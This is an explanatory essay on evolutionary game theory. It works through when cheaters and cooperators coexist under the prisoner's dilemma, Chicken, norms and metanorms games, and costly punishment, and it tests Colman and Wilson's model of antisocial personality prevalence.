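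Axelrod and Hamilton considered what happens if a few retaliators arrive in a cluster. If a proportion p of the retaliators' games are with each other and the rest are with defectors, they average 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p. The defectors still average 10 because they hardly ever meet retaliators. The retaliators therefore score higher once p exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Axelrod imagined a business-school class whose graduates join different firms and return cooperation for cooperation. Their firms benefit from this approach even if only one in twenty of their dealings is with another such firm.

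Clustering matters less as the retaliators multiply, because they meet one another more often by chance. Once they make up 1/17 of the population, they can spread even if everyone pairs at random. Both thresholds depend heavily on how long games last:

| w | Expected rounds | Games within the cluster needed to start | Share of population needed with random pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 2 | 20% | no share is enough |
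| 2/3 | 3 | 14% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.9965 (second tournament) | 289 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When games last only two rounds on average, a cluster of retaliators can still establish itself, but its members must keep meeting one another more often than they would by chance. In games as long as those in Axelrod's second tournament, a few retaliators in a large population would be almost enough to establish the strategy.

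Kinship can also help cooperation get started. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier cooperate can spread by helping other carriers, even if the individual does somewhat worse. Taylor and Nowak represent this by adding the partner's payoff, multiplied by their relatedness r, to a player's own, then dividing by 1 + r to keep the pair's total unchanged. Applied to the repeated game, their method gives a lone retaliator among defectors (9 + 14r)/(1 + r), while the defectors still get 10. The retaliator loses 1 point by cooperating first and gives its partner 4, so it does better than the defectors if r is more than 1/4. Full siblings, with r at 1/2, meet this condition, while half-siblings, at exactly 1/4, only break even.

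Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that cooperation might begin among close relatives and then spread beyond them. Animals often can't be sure who their relatives are, and a partner's willingness to return help is one clue to kinship. Animals that stop helping when they get no help in return would be using that clue, and the same behaviour would later protect them with non-relatives. Their example was a sea bass in which each fish is both male and female. Partners take turns laying eggs, which take more energy to produce than sperm, and pairs tend to break up if one fish doesn't do its share. Eric Fischer had suggested that the species was once sparser and more inbred, so the arrangement may have started between relatives.

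Clustering does not help defectors in the same way. A defector in a population of tit for tat earns 14 points from each retaliator it meets and only 10 from another defector. If a proportion p of its games are with other defectors, it averages 14 − 4p. The more defectors cluster, the further they fall below the 30 that retaliators earn from one another. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that clustering does not help any strategy invade a population of tit for tat when w is high enough. Members of the cluster cannot earn more than 30 from one another, because two players of the same strategy cannot average more than they would from mutual cooperation, and they cannot earn more than 30 from tit for tat either.

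Axelrod called this asymmetry a ratchet and wrote of reciprocity that "once it gets going, it gets stronger and stronger". The process he described works against cheaters when they become rare, although mistakes, mutation and drift can weaken it.

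## Which payoff orderings let cheaters and cooperators coexist?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone retaliator among defectors loses in the first round because S is smaller than P. If S were larger than P, the lone retaliator would gain. Cheaters and cooperators could then coexist in a stable mixture, even in single encounters where nobody can retaliate.

### The coexistence rule

Suppose a population contains only cooperators and defectors, who meet at random for single encounters. If x is the defectors' share, the average payoffs are:

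- cooperators: R(1 − x) + Sx
- defectors: T(1 − x) + Px

The defectors' lead over the cooperators is therefore

(T − R)(1 − x) − (S − P)x

When defectors are very rare, x is close to 0 and their lead is T − R. When they are nearly universal, it is −(S − P). In a stable mixture, defectors must earn more than cooperators when rare and less when common, so the game needs both T > R and S > P. The lead then falls in a straight line as x rises, and it reaches zero at

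x = (T − R)/(T − R + S − P)

Defectors spread when their share of the population is below its equilibrium value and decline when it is above. A player gains T − R by defecting against a cooperator and S − P by cooperating with a defector. The equilibrium share of defectors is smaller when S − P is larger relative to T − R.

Salagnac and Wakeley (2020), in *The Consequences of Switching Strategies in a Two-Player Iterated Survival Game*, use the same two comparisons to sort symmetric two-player games into four classes. If R is larger than P and there are no ties, each class has its own outcome:

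| | S < P | S > P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T > R | Prisoner's dilemma: defectors take over | Chicken: a stable mixture |
| T < R | Stag hunt, a coordination game: the starting mixture decides who takes over | Harmony game: cooperators take over |

### From the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. The payoff order is T > R > S > P, which is the prisoner's dilemma order with S and P swapped.

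In the snowdrift version, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift, and getting home is worth 5 points to each. Clearing the road takes 4 points' worth of work, which they split if both dig. A driver who stays in the car while the other digs gets 5, two who dig together get 3 each, and one who digs alone gets 1. If neither digs, both get 0.

These are the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs with the values of P and S exchanged. Staying in the car still pays if the other driver is going to dig. But if the other driver refuses, digging alone is better than spending the night in the snow. The defectors' lead, which was 2 − x in the prisoner's dilemma, becomes 2 − 3x and reaches zero when two-thirds of the population defects. The replicator dynamics lead there from either side:

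| Generation | Starting with 1% defectors | Starting with 99% defectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 11% | 68% |
| 10 | 48% | 67% |
| 20 | 67% | 67% |

This is the kind of negative frequency-dependent selection the popular claim requires. It comes entirely from the payoffs, because the drivers meet once, remember nothing and cannot retaliate.

Players in the mixture also average only 1.67 points each, when they would get 3 if they all dug. In some versions of Chicken, though, a population does better with some defectors than with none. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* analyses a version in which T exceeds R by the same amount as S exceeds P, so half the population defects at equilibrium. If T is 5, R is 3, S is 2 and P is 0, a cooperator and a defector together earn 7 points, while two cooperators earn only 6. The population's average payoff would be highest,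 at 3.06 points, with one defector in eight, but selection takes it to one in two, where the average is 2.5.

Lipman (1986), in *Cooperation among egoists in Prisoners' Dilemma and Chicken games*, applied Axelrod's approach to a game that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken as special cases. He concluded that the main barrier to cooperation in Chicken is that cooperating may not be socially optimal, although strong forces push players towards whatever is socially optimal.

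### Payoffs that give 2 per cent

For defectors to make up 2 per cent of the population rather than two-thirds, S − P must be 49 times as large as T − R. The snowdrift game meets this condition if getting home is worth 51 points and clearing the road subtracts 2. Then T is 51, R is 50, S is 49 and P is 0, and the defectors' share is 1/(1 + 49), or 2 per cent. Compared with digging, staying in the car gains a driver 1 point if the other driver digs and loses 49 if the other doesn't.

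Chicken can keep cheaters rare if cheating a cooperator brings little extra and two cheaters who meet do each other great harm. The payoff order alone does not make them rare. In a snowdrift game with benefit b and digging cost c, the defectors' share is c/(2b − c), which can take any value between 0 and 100 per cent. Small changes in the payoffs can change this share considerably. With a benefit of 51 points, raising the cost of digging from 2 points to 4 doubles the share from 2 to about 4 per cent, and raising it to 10 gives 11 per cent.

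Selection towards such a low equilibrium can be weak. If the defectors' share in this example falls from 2 to 1 per cent, they earn only half a point more than cooperators, who earn about 50. Their share then grows by a factor of about 1.01 per generation and takes around 55 generations to return to 1.5 per cent. In a small population, chance could easily change the share more than selection does.

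### Treating a whole repeated game as one game

The same rule works for repeated games if total payoffs replace the payoffs of a single round. For tit for tat and always defect in the prisoner's dilemma with w at 0.9, the totals replacing R, T, P and S are 30, 14, 10 and 9. Both conditions for a stable mixture fail, since 14 is less than 30 and 9 is less than 10. Retaliation turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and the formula puts the tipping point at 94 per cent defectors.

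A longer relationship changes the comparison between T and R but not the one between S and P. Tit for tat and always defect play differently against a persistent defector only in the first round, so their totals differ by S − P however long the game lasts.

In the repeated snowdrift game, S − P is positive. With the original payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0), a lone retaliator among defectors gets 1 point while the defectors get nothing from each other, so retaliators can always invade. A defector gets 5 points from each tit-for-tat partner and nothing afterwards, while two tit-for-tat players expect 3/(1 − w) each. Defectors can therefore invade only if 5 > 3/(1 − w), or w < 0.4.

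| w | Expected rounds | Tit for tat's total with its own kind | Defectors' share at equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 4.29 | 42% |
| 0.39 | 1.64 | 4.92 | 7.6% |
| 0.4 or more | 1.67 or more | 5 or more | none |

Longer relationships therefore remove defectors here too, and more thoroughly than in the prisoner's dilemma. Once w is above 0.4, retaliators spread from any starting mixture, even if everyone else defects. The equilibrium share of defectors is above zero but no more than 5 per cent only when w is between about 0.394 and 0.4, so with these payoffs a population would need relationships of almost exactly the right length to keep a few defectors.

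### Exploiters who take turns

Persistent defectors are not the only possible exploiters. In the repeated snowdrift game, the alternating strategy, which defects first and then cooperates and defects by turns, survives in long relationships. With w at 0.9, the expected totals are:

| Player | Partner | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternating | Tit for tat | 31.1 |
| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | 30.0 |
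| Tit for tat | Alternating | 28.9 |
| Alternating | Alternating | 14.2 |

These totals have the payoff order of Chicken, and the formula gives a stable mixture with one alternating player in fifteen, or 6.7 per cent. A persistent defector could not invade this mixture, because the defector would average about 6 points while the others averaged about 30. For these payoffs, the alternating players' share is 2(1 − w)/3, which falls to 2 per cent when w is 0.97.

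Two drivers who take turns digging do the same total work as two who share it every time. Against tit for tat, the alternating player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in the next, and repeats this pattern, averaging the same 3 points per round that mutual cooperation gives. But the 5 comes first, and the relationship may end before the alternating player's turn to dig, so it does slightly better than the retaliators around it. Two alternating players do badly together because they both stay in their cars in every odd-numbered round.

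This mixture comes closer to the popular claim than anything in Axelrod's tournaments, because most players retaliate, relationships are long, and selection maintains a small minority of exploiters. But these exploiters are mild, since they accept retaliation and then do their share of the digging. They also depend on taking turns being as good as cooperating every time. If digging together were more efficient, so that R was 3.5 instead of 3, alternating would no longer score higher than steady cooperation once w reached 0.6. The exploiters also need victims who forgive, since an alternating player would expect only 9.7 points at w = 0.9 against grim trigger, which never forgives.

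The alternating strategy can turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into Chicken. Under the standard payoffs this happens when w is between 1/2 and 2/3, the range in which tit for tat can resist persistent defectors but not alternating players. At w = 0.6, tit for tat and the alternating strategy would each make up half the population if they were the only strategies. However, a persistent defector entering that mixture would earn 6.4 points to the residents' 6.1, so the mixture would not last. At w = 0.66, persistent defectors can no longer enter, and the alternating players' share is about 6 per cent, falling to zero at 2/3. T > R > P > S in each round therefore doesn't rule out a stable minority of exploiters, but the minority is small only for a narrow range of w.

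### When a cheater needs its victim alive

Repetition can also create Chicken without any retaliation. Salagnac and Wakeley study pairs of animals that face a series of dangers together, such as attacks by a predator. The payoffs are chances of survival. An animal whose partner has died faces the remaining dangers alone, so a defector that gets its partner killed may lower its own chance of surviving them.

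Suppose that when a defector and a cooperator are attacked together, the defector has a 98 per cent chance of surviving and the cooperator has an 80 per cent chance. Two cooperators have a 90 per cent chance each, and two defectors have an 82 per cent chance each. These chances form a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that an animal left alone never survives the next attack.

To survive two attacks, a defector paired with a cooperator must survive the first, still have a living partner, and then survive the second. The probability is 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.98, or 77 per cent. For an animal in a pair of cooperators it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. A cooperator paired with a defector has a 63 per cent chance, and each of two defectors has a 55 per cent chance. Over two attacks, the game is Chicken. Repeating the calculation for longer games gives:

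| Attacks | Class of the whole game | Defectors' share at equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% |
| 2 | Chicken | 34% |
| 3 | Chicken | 9% |
| 4 | Harmony game | none |

In this example, the cooperators and defectors never change their behaviour. Salagnac and Wakeley allow animals to switch from cooperating to defecting partway through, and show that when each attack is a prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last attack always improves an animal's own chances. The best strategies typically involve a few defections at the end, even in very long games. A population that could evolve such strategies might replace its few constant defectors with animals that all defect late.

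### Colman's objection to Mealey

Mealey's hypothesis that selection keeps sociopaths at a low frequency rested partly on the prisoner's dilemma. In *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria*, a commentary on her article, Colman (1995) objected that her two-person model was the wrong one and proposed a version of Chicken in which members of a population meet in random pairs. Such a population would evolve to an equilibrium with a fixed proportion of exploitative and risky choices, as her hypothesis requires.

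The coexistence rule supports Colman's objection, since the prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet the condition S > P, under which cooperating with a defector pays more than mutual defection. Chicken also fits the idea that antisocial behaviour is risky, because a defector who meets another defector gets the worst payoff, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is the safe choice.

However, Colman's equilibrium is a proportion of exploitative choices, not of the fixed type of person in Mealey's hypothesis. Average payoffs in the 2 per cent snowdrift game are the same whether one driver in fifty always stays in the car or every driver does so one time in fifty, so Chicken alone doesn't explain why a few individuals would do most of the defecting.

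### The Colman and Wilson model

Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, developed Colman's suggestion into a model of a whole population. They wanted to explain why this disorder, diagnosed in people who persistently violate the rights of others, is about equally common in very different societies despite growing efforts to reduce antisocial behaviour. They extended a two-person game of Chicken to many players and applied the replicator dynamics. The population settled at a stable equilibrium with a fixed proportion of habitually antisocial individuals. With suitable payoffs, this proportion matched the disorder's known prevalence, which Times Higher Education gave as 2 per cent in its report on the work.

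The match is weak evidence for the model, because suitable Chicken payoffs can produce any proportion of defectors. The payoffs 51, 50, 49 and 0 give 2 per cent, but they don't come from measurements of what antisocial people gain and lose. Stability across societies is a harder test, because it would require the ratio of T − R to S − P to be nearly the same everywhere. In the snowdrift example, a small change in the cost of digging doubled the share of defectors.

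Colman and Wilson also reported an unexpected result. Prevalence is necessarily low, they wrote, when the relative gain from behaving antisocially towards a cooperator is much smaller than the "relative loss to the cooperator". In the two-person formula, the gain is clearly T − R. The most natural reading of the loss is R − S, the amount a cooperator loses when the other player defects, but that quantity does not determine the equilibrium:

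| T | R | S | P | Gain to the defector (T − R) | Loss to the cooperator (R − S) | S − P | Defectors' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 50 | 49 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| 51 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 49 | 1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, defectors harm cooperators 49 times as much as they benefit themselves, yet they make up half the population. In the top row, the harm equals the benefit, and defectors are rare. The statement agrees with the formula if the "loss" means S − P, which is what a player facing a defector would lose by switching from cooperation to defection. This reading suggests that antisocial people are rare because they do so badly against each other, rather than because they hurt their victims badly, as reading the "loss" as the victim's would suggest.

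### Do others replace removed offenders?

Colman and Wilson concluded from their model that if people adopt antisocial behaviour by copying others, removing antisocial individuals from society will lead others to take their places until the population is back at equilibrium. Times Higher Education reported this as a finding that the "prison works" policy is futile.

The argument holds for a single round of removals. In the 2 per cent snowdrift game, locking up half the defectors leaves the rest earning slightly more than the cooperators, so defecting spreads again. But defectors take about 55 generations to regain half of their lost share of the population. That could be quick if a generation is a round of people copying one another, and almost 1,400 years if it is a human generation of 25 years.

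Continued removal, by contrast, changes the equilibrium itself. Suppose the authorities remove 1 per cent of the defectors in every generation before anyone can copy them. Defecting then spreads as if its payoff were 1 per cent lower, and the equilibrium share falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If they remove 2 per cent of the defectors each time, defecting dies out. Defectors are rare in this example because cheating a cooperator gains little more than cooperating with one, so a small additional risk is enough to make it unprofitable. A stable equilibrium therefore does not by itself make continued enforcement futile, although with other payoffs a 2 per cent equilibrium could be harder to shift.

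### When the payoffs evolve

All these calculations treat the payoffs as fixed. In nature, they may depend on how much an organism invests in cooperation, which can also evolve. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) simulated populations of 100 players in which both strategies and payoffs could mutate. The players played an endlessly repeated donation game with cost C and benefit B. Each strategy was a set of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

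The simulations began with a benefit (B) of 3 and a cost (C) of 1. When only strategies could mutate, cooperation quickly became common. Stewart and Plotkin then let payoffs mutate as well, with each extra point of cost bringing 1.25 extra points of benefit. Costs and benefits rose, and cooperation collapsed.

At first most players cooperate with each other and earn B − C, so selection favours mutations that increase B − C. But these mutations also reduce the ratio of benefit to cost, on which the stability of cooperation depends. Under this trade-off, when the cost reaches 9 the benefit is 13, so mutual cooperation pays 4 points instead of 2, but the ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.4. Under Stewart and Plotkin's conditions, win-stay, lose-shift can resist invasion only if the benefit is more than twice the cost, so it is stable at the start but can be invaded at these later payoffs. Under the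 same conditions, a generous form of tit for tat can initially forgive up to two-thirds of defections and still resist invasion, but only 31 per cent at the later payoffs. As fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion, populations spend more of their time defecting, and average payoffs often fall even though the reward for mutual cooperation keeps rising.

In another set of simulations, players could evolve to recover part of the benefit they lost by cooperating with a defector. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the few remaining cooperators then recovered more and more of the benefit, until S exceeded P and the prisoner's dilemma had become the snowdrift game. Strategies that alternated between cooperating and defecting then dominated. If cooperators recover the whole benefit, with B at 13 and C at 9, two players who take turns average 8.5 points a round, while two who always cooperate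 get 4.

The published frequencies are the proportions of 100,000 simulated populations that were close to each type of strategy, not the equilibrium share of cheaters within a population. Mutations were so rare that one strategy usually replaced another before the next mutation appeared. The collapse of cooperation depends on how costs rise with benefits. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised the benefit without raising the cost, and it became more common when costs rose faster than benefits.

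Evolving payoffs can also favour cooperation. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) models predators that hunt in pairs, loosely inspired by lions. Each predator either stalks or chases prey, and its body size affects what it can catch, how much it eats and how much it leaves for an unsuccessful partner. The payoffs therefore change as body size evolves, and in the paper's example the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to Chicken and then to a harmony game.

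Along such a path, S first rises above P, and T later falls below R. Between these two points, the equilibrium frequency of defection drops gradually from 100 per cent to zero, passing through 5 per cent and 2 per cent on the way. A biologist who sampled the population at that stage would find little enough cheating to pass the rarity test, but continued evolution of the payoffs would eventually eliminate the cheating.

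## What happens when punishing is costly?

Cooperators can also punish defectors by giving up some of their own payoff to make defection less profitable. This can stop defectors even when refusing to cooperate with them would not. But second-order free riders, who cooperate without punishing, get the same protection without this loss, so selection may remove the punishers and let the defectors return.

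### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod modelled 20 players with repeated chances to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. A player who defects gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 players loses 1 point. If everyone defects at every chance, each player gains 3 points and loses 19 in each round.

Before deciding whether to defect, a player knows the probability, from 0 to 1, that each of the other players would see the defection. Any player who sees a defection can punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Players lose no points by watching for defections.

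Two inherited numbers, boldness and vengefulness, determine what a player does. A player defects if the probability of being seen is lower than its boldness, and punishes each defection it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Both numbers can take eight values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-seventh, and are random in the first generation. After four rounds the players reproduce. Those who score at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it have none, and the rest have one. Mutation occasionally changes an offspring's boldness or vengefulness.

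Axelrod ran the model five times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with almost no boldness and a moderate level of vengefulness, which partly established a norm against defecting. Two runs ended with little of either. In the other two, boldness was high and vengefulness had almost disappeared.

These results came from different stages of the same sequence. Boldness and vengefulness both start at about one-half on average. A player who defects gains 3 points. But if each of the other players has an even chance of seeing the defection, nine or ten will see it and about half of those will punish it, so the defector loses more than 40 points. Boldness therefore falls quickly.

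Vengefulness then declines. A punisher loses 2 points to take 9 from one of its 19 rivals, which lowers their average score by about half a point. Each punishment therefore leaves the punisher about 1.5 points further behind the others' average. Once few players punish, defecting raises a player's score again and boldness returns.

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations each. The norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected from his five short runs.

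### Metanorms

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that players should also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. Each of the 18 other players has the same chance of noticing this failure as of noticing the original defection. As with punishing a defection, the punished player loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. A player's vengefulness determines how readily it punishes both defectors and those who spare them.

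This time the norm became established in all five runs. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

### How much defection pays when everyone punishes

Suppose that everyone punishes every defection they see. A player with boldness b takes a fraction b of its chances to defect. The probability of being seen on those occasions ranges from 0 to b, so it averages b/2. For each chance to defect, the expected effects are:

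- the player gains 3b from defecting and loses 19 × 9 × b²/2 in punishment
- every other player loses b from the defection and 2 × b²/2 from punishing it.

Selection in this model depends on how a player scores relative to the others, so the harm it does them counts in its favour. Its lead over a player who never defects is

(3 + 1)b − (19 × 9 − 2)b²/2 = 4b − 169b²/2

The lead is greatest where its slope, 4 − 169b, is zero, so selection favours a boldness of 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. Galan and Izquierdo obtain the same figure for the metanorms game, because nobody fails to punish and metanorms therefore have no effect.

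In such a population, everyone defects at about one opportunity in 42, when they are almost sure of not being seen. About 80 per cent of these defections have no witness. A low rate of cheating persists here without a separate type of cheater. It also doesn't depend on negative frequency-dependent selection, since the formula for the lead does not include how often the other players defect.

If players punish only a fraction V of the defections they see, the favoured boldness rises to 4/(169V):

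| Share of seen defections punished | Favoured boldness |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 2.4% or less | 100% |

Halving punishment makes little difference at first, but once punishment is rare, a further decline makes defection widespread again.

Axelrod's program could not reach 2.4 per cent, because its lowest boldness above zero was one-seventh. At that level, a player scores 1.2 points less per round than one who never defects. Selection in the program therefore favoured never defecting, as long as everyone punished.

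### What happened in longer runs

Galan and Izquierdo also ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was established in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The metanorm fails when defection becomes too rare. If players defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, a witness who doesn't punish them is also very unlikely to be seen. The witness can then avoid the payoff loss from punishing with little risk of being punished for it.

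Suppose everyone else punishes every defection and every failure to punish, and all players have boldness B. A player who never punishes saves 19B² points a round but loses 1,026B³ to metanorm punishment. The loss contains B³ because somebody must defect, the player must see it, and a third player must see the player do nothing. After allowing for the effects on the other players' scores, the non-punisher leads them by 14.5B² − 1,014B³, which is positive when B is below about 1.4 per cent.

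That is not far below the 2.4 per cent that selection favours. The same calculation fits two variations that Galan and Izquierdo tried:

| Version of the metanorms game | Favoured boldness if everyone punishes | Not punishing pays if boldness is below | Result of the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axelrod's payoffs | 2.4% | 1.4% | the norm usually collapses eventually |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | 6.5% | 1.4% | the norm holds in almost all runs |
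| Metanorm penalty and its cost divided by 10 | 2.4% | 14% | the norm collapses quickly |

A greater temptation to defect makes the norm more secure, because players defect often enough for others to notice who fails to punish. The third version is arguably the most realistic. Galan and Izquierdo cite the observation that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness. Under Axelrod's payoffs, a player could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish.

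Chance also helps the norm collapse. When nobody defects, all players score the same whatever their vengefulness, so vengefulness can drift. If it has drifted low enough by the time someone defects, selection favours more defection. Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed sooner when they cut the mutation rate to a tenth, which gave populations longer to drift between mutations. The outcome also depended on the rule for choosing parents. In one alternative, the program repeatedly picked two players at random and copied the one with the higher score. The norm then collapsed quickly and almost always stayed collapsed.

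Favourable starting conditions can therefore delay the collapse but not prevent it. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, so the proportion of time a population spends in each state eventually stops depending on how it started. Without mutation, a population whose players all had the same strategy would keep it forever.

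### Punishers and reluctant cooperators

Punishment in the norms game lowers a defector's score but doesn't change its behaviour. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes this from "labor recruitment", in which punishment makes free riders start cooperating. The punisher may then recover the cost of punishing from their later cooperation.

Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled this second effect in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In their model, punishers cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't, while reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them and cooperate afterwards. The two types can coexist if an individual gains more from the group's cooperation than it loses by single-handedly forcing all the others to cooperate. Sometimes a third type, which cooperates but never punishes, persists alongside them.

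This is the classic model of punishment that comes closest to the popular claim about cheaters. To see which type ends up rare, suppose that players form random groups of ten and expect to stay together for ten rounds. A contributor gives up 1 point to produce 3, which the group shares equally, so the contributor gets back 0.3 and loses 0.7 overall. A punisher gives up 1 point to take 1 from another player.

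A lone punisher among nine reluctant cooperators loses 0.7 points by contributing in the first round and 9 by punishing everyone else. All ten then contribute for an expected nine rounds and earn 18 points each. The punisher finishes with 8.3 points, while reluctant cooperators in groups without a punisher get nothing, so punishers spread when they are rare.

As they spread, more reluctant cooperators find themselves in a group that somebody else has already forced to cooperate. If x is the punishers' share of the population, their lead over the reluctant cooperators is

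18(1 − x)⁹ − 0.7 − 9(1 − x) + 9x

The first term is the value of being the only punisher in the group, multiplied by the chance that there is no other. The next two are the costs of contributing in the first round and of punishing, and the last is the punishment that a reluctant cooperator suffers. The lead falls to zero when punishers make up about 8 per cent of the population, and selection returns the population to that mixture after a small disturbance. (There is also a tipping point at 54 per cent, above which punishers eliminate the reluctant cooperators.)

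At the stable mixture, punishers are a small minority, and 92 per cent of players start by defecting. About four groups in ten contain no punisher and never cooperate. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the general result similarly, saying that punishers who benefit enough from punishing may increase at first but "cannot exceed a modest frequency".

The proportions can be reversed if players interact in pairs. Take the standard prisoner's dilemma with w at 0.9, and let punishing again cost 1 point and take 1. The expected totals are:

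| Player | Partner | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punisher | Punisher | 30 |
| Reluctant cooperator | Punisher | 5 − 1 + 27 = 31 |
| Punisher | Reluctant cooperator | 0 − 1 + 27 = 26 |
| Reluctant cooperator | Reluctant cooperator | 10 |

These totals have the payoff order of Chicken, and the coexistence rule gives a stable mixture in which one player in 17, or about 6 per cent, is a reluctant cooperator who cheats until caught. The rest cooperate and punish cheaters.

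However, this mixture depends on reluctant cooperators giving in to a penalty too small to make cooperating worthwhile. Someone who ignored the punishment and defected in every round would get 5 − 1 = 4 points each time from a punisher who went on cooperating, or 40 in all, so persistent defectors would invade. A penalty of more than 2 points would stop them, but it would also make a single defection unprofitable and so eliminate the reluctant cooperators.

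### Punishing those who do not punish

Boyd and Richerson found another possible outcome, in which no defectors persist. They showed that a strategy they called moralistic, which punishes both defectors and anyone who fails to punish, can be evolutionarily stable if the punishment is severe enough.

In the example with groups of ten, a player who refuses to contribute to a moralistic group saves 0.7 points and loses 9, because all nine of the others punish. A player who contributes but spares a defector saves 1 point and loses 8, so neither can invade. This calculation doesn't include the benefit that cooperation brings to the group, which explains the "anything else" in the paper's title. If the rule required everyone to throw away 5 points in each round, a player who broke it would save 5 and still lose 9.

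*Tit for Tattling* (2022) describes the strategy as recursive because it punishes those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish them, and so on. Such a rule can sustain itself once everyone follows it, but that does not explain how everyone came to follow it. It also needs occasional violations. If nobody breaks the rule, nobody can tell who would have enforced it, and unwillingness to punish can spread unnoticed, as it did in the metanorms game.

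Axelrod's version also depended on the assumption that people who punish defectors are equally ready to punish those who let defectors off. Galan and Izquierdo argue that without this link the norm would be unlikely to last, because players could follow it without giving up any payoff to enforce it.

### How second-order free riders wear punishment down

When everyone cooperates, second-order free riders and punishers earn the same, because there is nobody to punish. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010) points out that a gene for punishing is then no longer under selection and should drift, so punishers can decline by chance alone.

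Repeated invasions by defectors make the punishers' decline systematic. In the model from *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012), a mixture of punishers and second-order free riders can resist defectors as long as punishers are common enough. But each time a few defectors arrive through mutation or immigration, only the punishers give up payoff to remove them, so the punishers' share of the population is slightly lower after each successful defence.

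Suppose the players in the groups of ten meet for only one round, and defectors don't respond to punishment. A defector saves 0.7 points by not contributing and loses 1 point to each punisher among the nine others. Defectors therefore die out only if punishers make up more than 0.7/9, or about 8 per cent, of the population.

If punishers start at 50 per cent and a group of defectors making up 1 per cent of the population arrives, removing the defectors reduces the punishers to about 49.4 per cent. The losses grow as punishers become rarer, because defectors then survive for longer and need more punishing. When punishers make up 15 per cent, a similar group reduces them to about 13 per cent. After roughly 40 such arrivals, too few punishers are left to stop the next defectors from taking over.

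Before the collapse, a few defectors appear in this population from time to time among a large majority of cooperators. They fail the rarity test because they earn less than the cooperators whenever they are rare. Defectors eventually take over because the cooperators around them have changed.

Weak forces may be enough to prevent this erosion. *Tit for Tattling* notes that punishing costs almost nothing when defectors are rare, whereas the cost of cooperating stays the same however common cooperation is. Second-order free riders therefore have only a slight advantage over punishers when defectors are rare. A tendency to copy the majority can then preserve punishment, and so can sharing the cost of punishing across the group, for example by jointly ostracising an offender.

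### Defectors who hit back

The models so far assume that defectors do not retaliate when punished. In laboratory experiments, many people do, and this reduces cooperation. *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (Wolff, 2012) models how such retaliation could evolve.

Wolff's players meet repeatedly in groups of three. In the main example, contributing costs 1 point and gives 2 to each of the other players. Punishing costs 0.5 points and takes 1.5, and hitting back costs and takes the same. There are four types:

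- Conditional cooperators start by contributing, and continue if at least one other player contributed in the previous round.
- Punishers contribute and punish defectors, but become conditional cooperators if anyone hits back.
- Reluctant cooperators contribute nothing until someone punishes them, then act as conditional cooperators.
- Counter-punishers never contribute and always hit back.

A counter-punisher who meets two punishers loses 3 points to their punishment and 1 more by punishing them back. They then stop punishing it, and it benefits from their contributions for the rest of the game. If it contributed in every round instead, it would lose 1/(1 − w) points. This exceeds 4 when w is above 3/4, so counter-punishers can invade a population of punishers if relationships last more than four rounds on average. Longer relationships made cheating less profitable in Axelrod's model, but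 here they give a defector more time to benefit from having deterred its punishers.

When w is 0.8, the population can settle into a stable mixture without punishers. Half the players are conditional cooperators, and the other half are counter-punishers and reluctant cooperators, who behave identically when nobody punishes. Punishers cannot return if enough of the defecting half would retaliate.

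The conditional cooperators survive because two in the same group can sustain each other. They earn 1 point each per round, while a defector in their group earns 4. If a group contains two defectors, the lone cooperator gives up after the first round, and the defectors get nothing more. Defectors therefore do well when they are rare enough that each is the only one in its group. Defectors can persist because a cooperator who withholds contributions from one would also hurt the other cooperator, a problem that doesn't arise in pairs.

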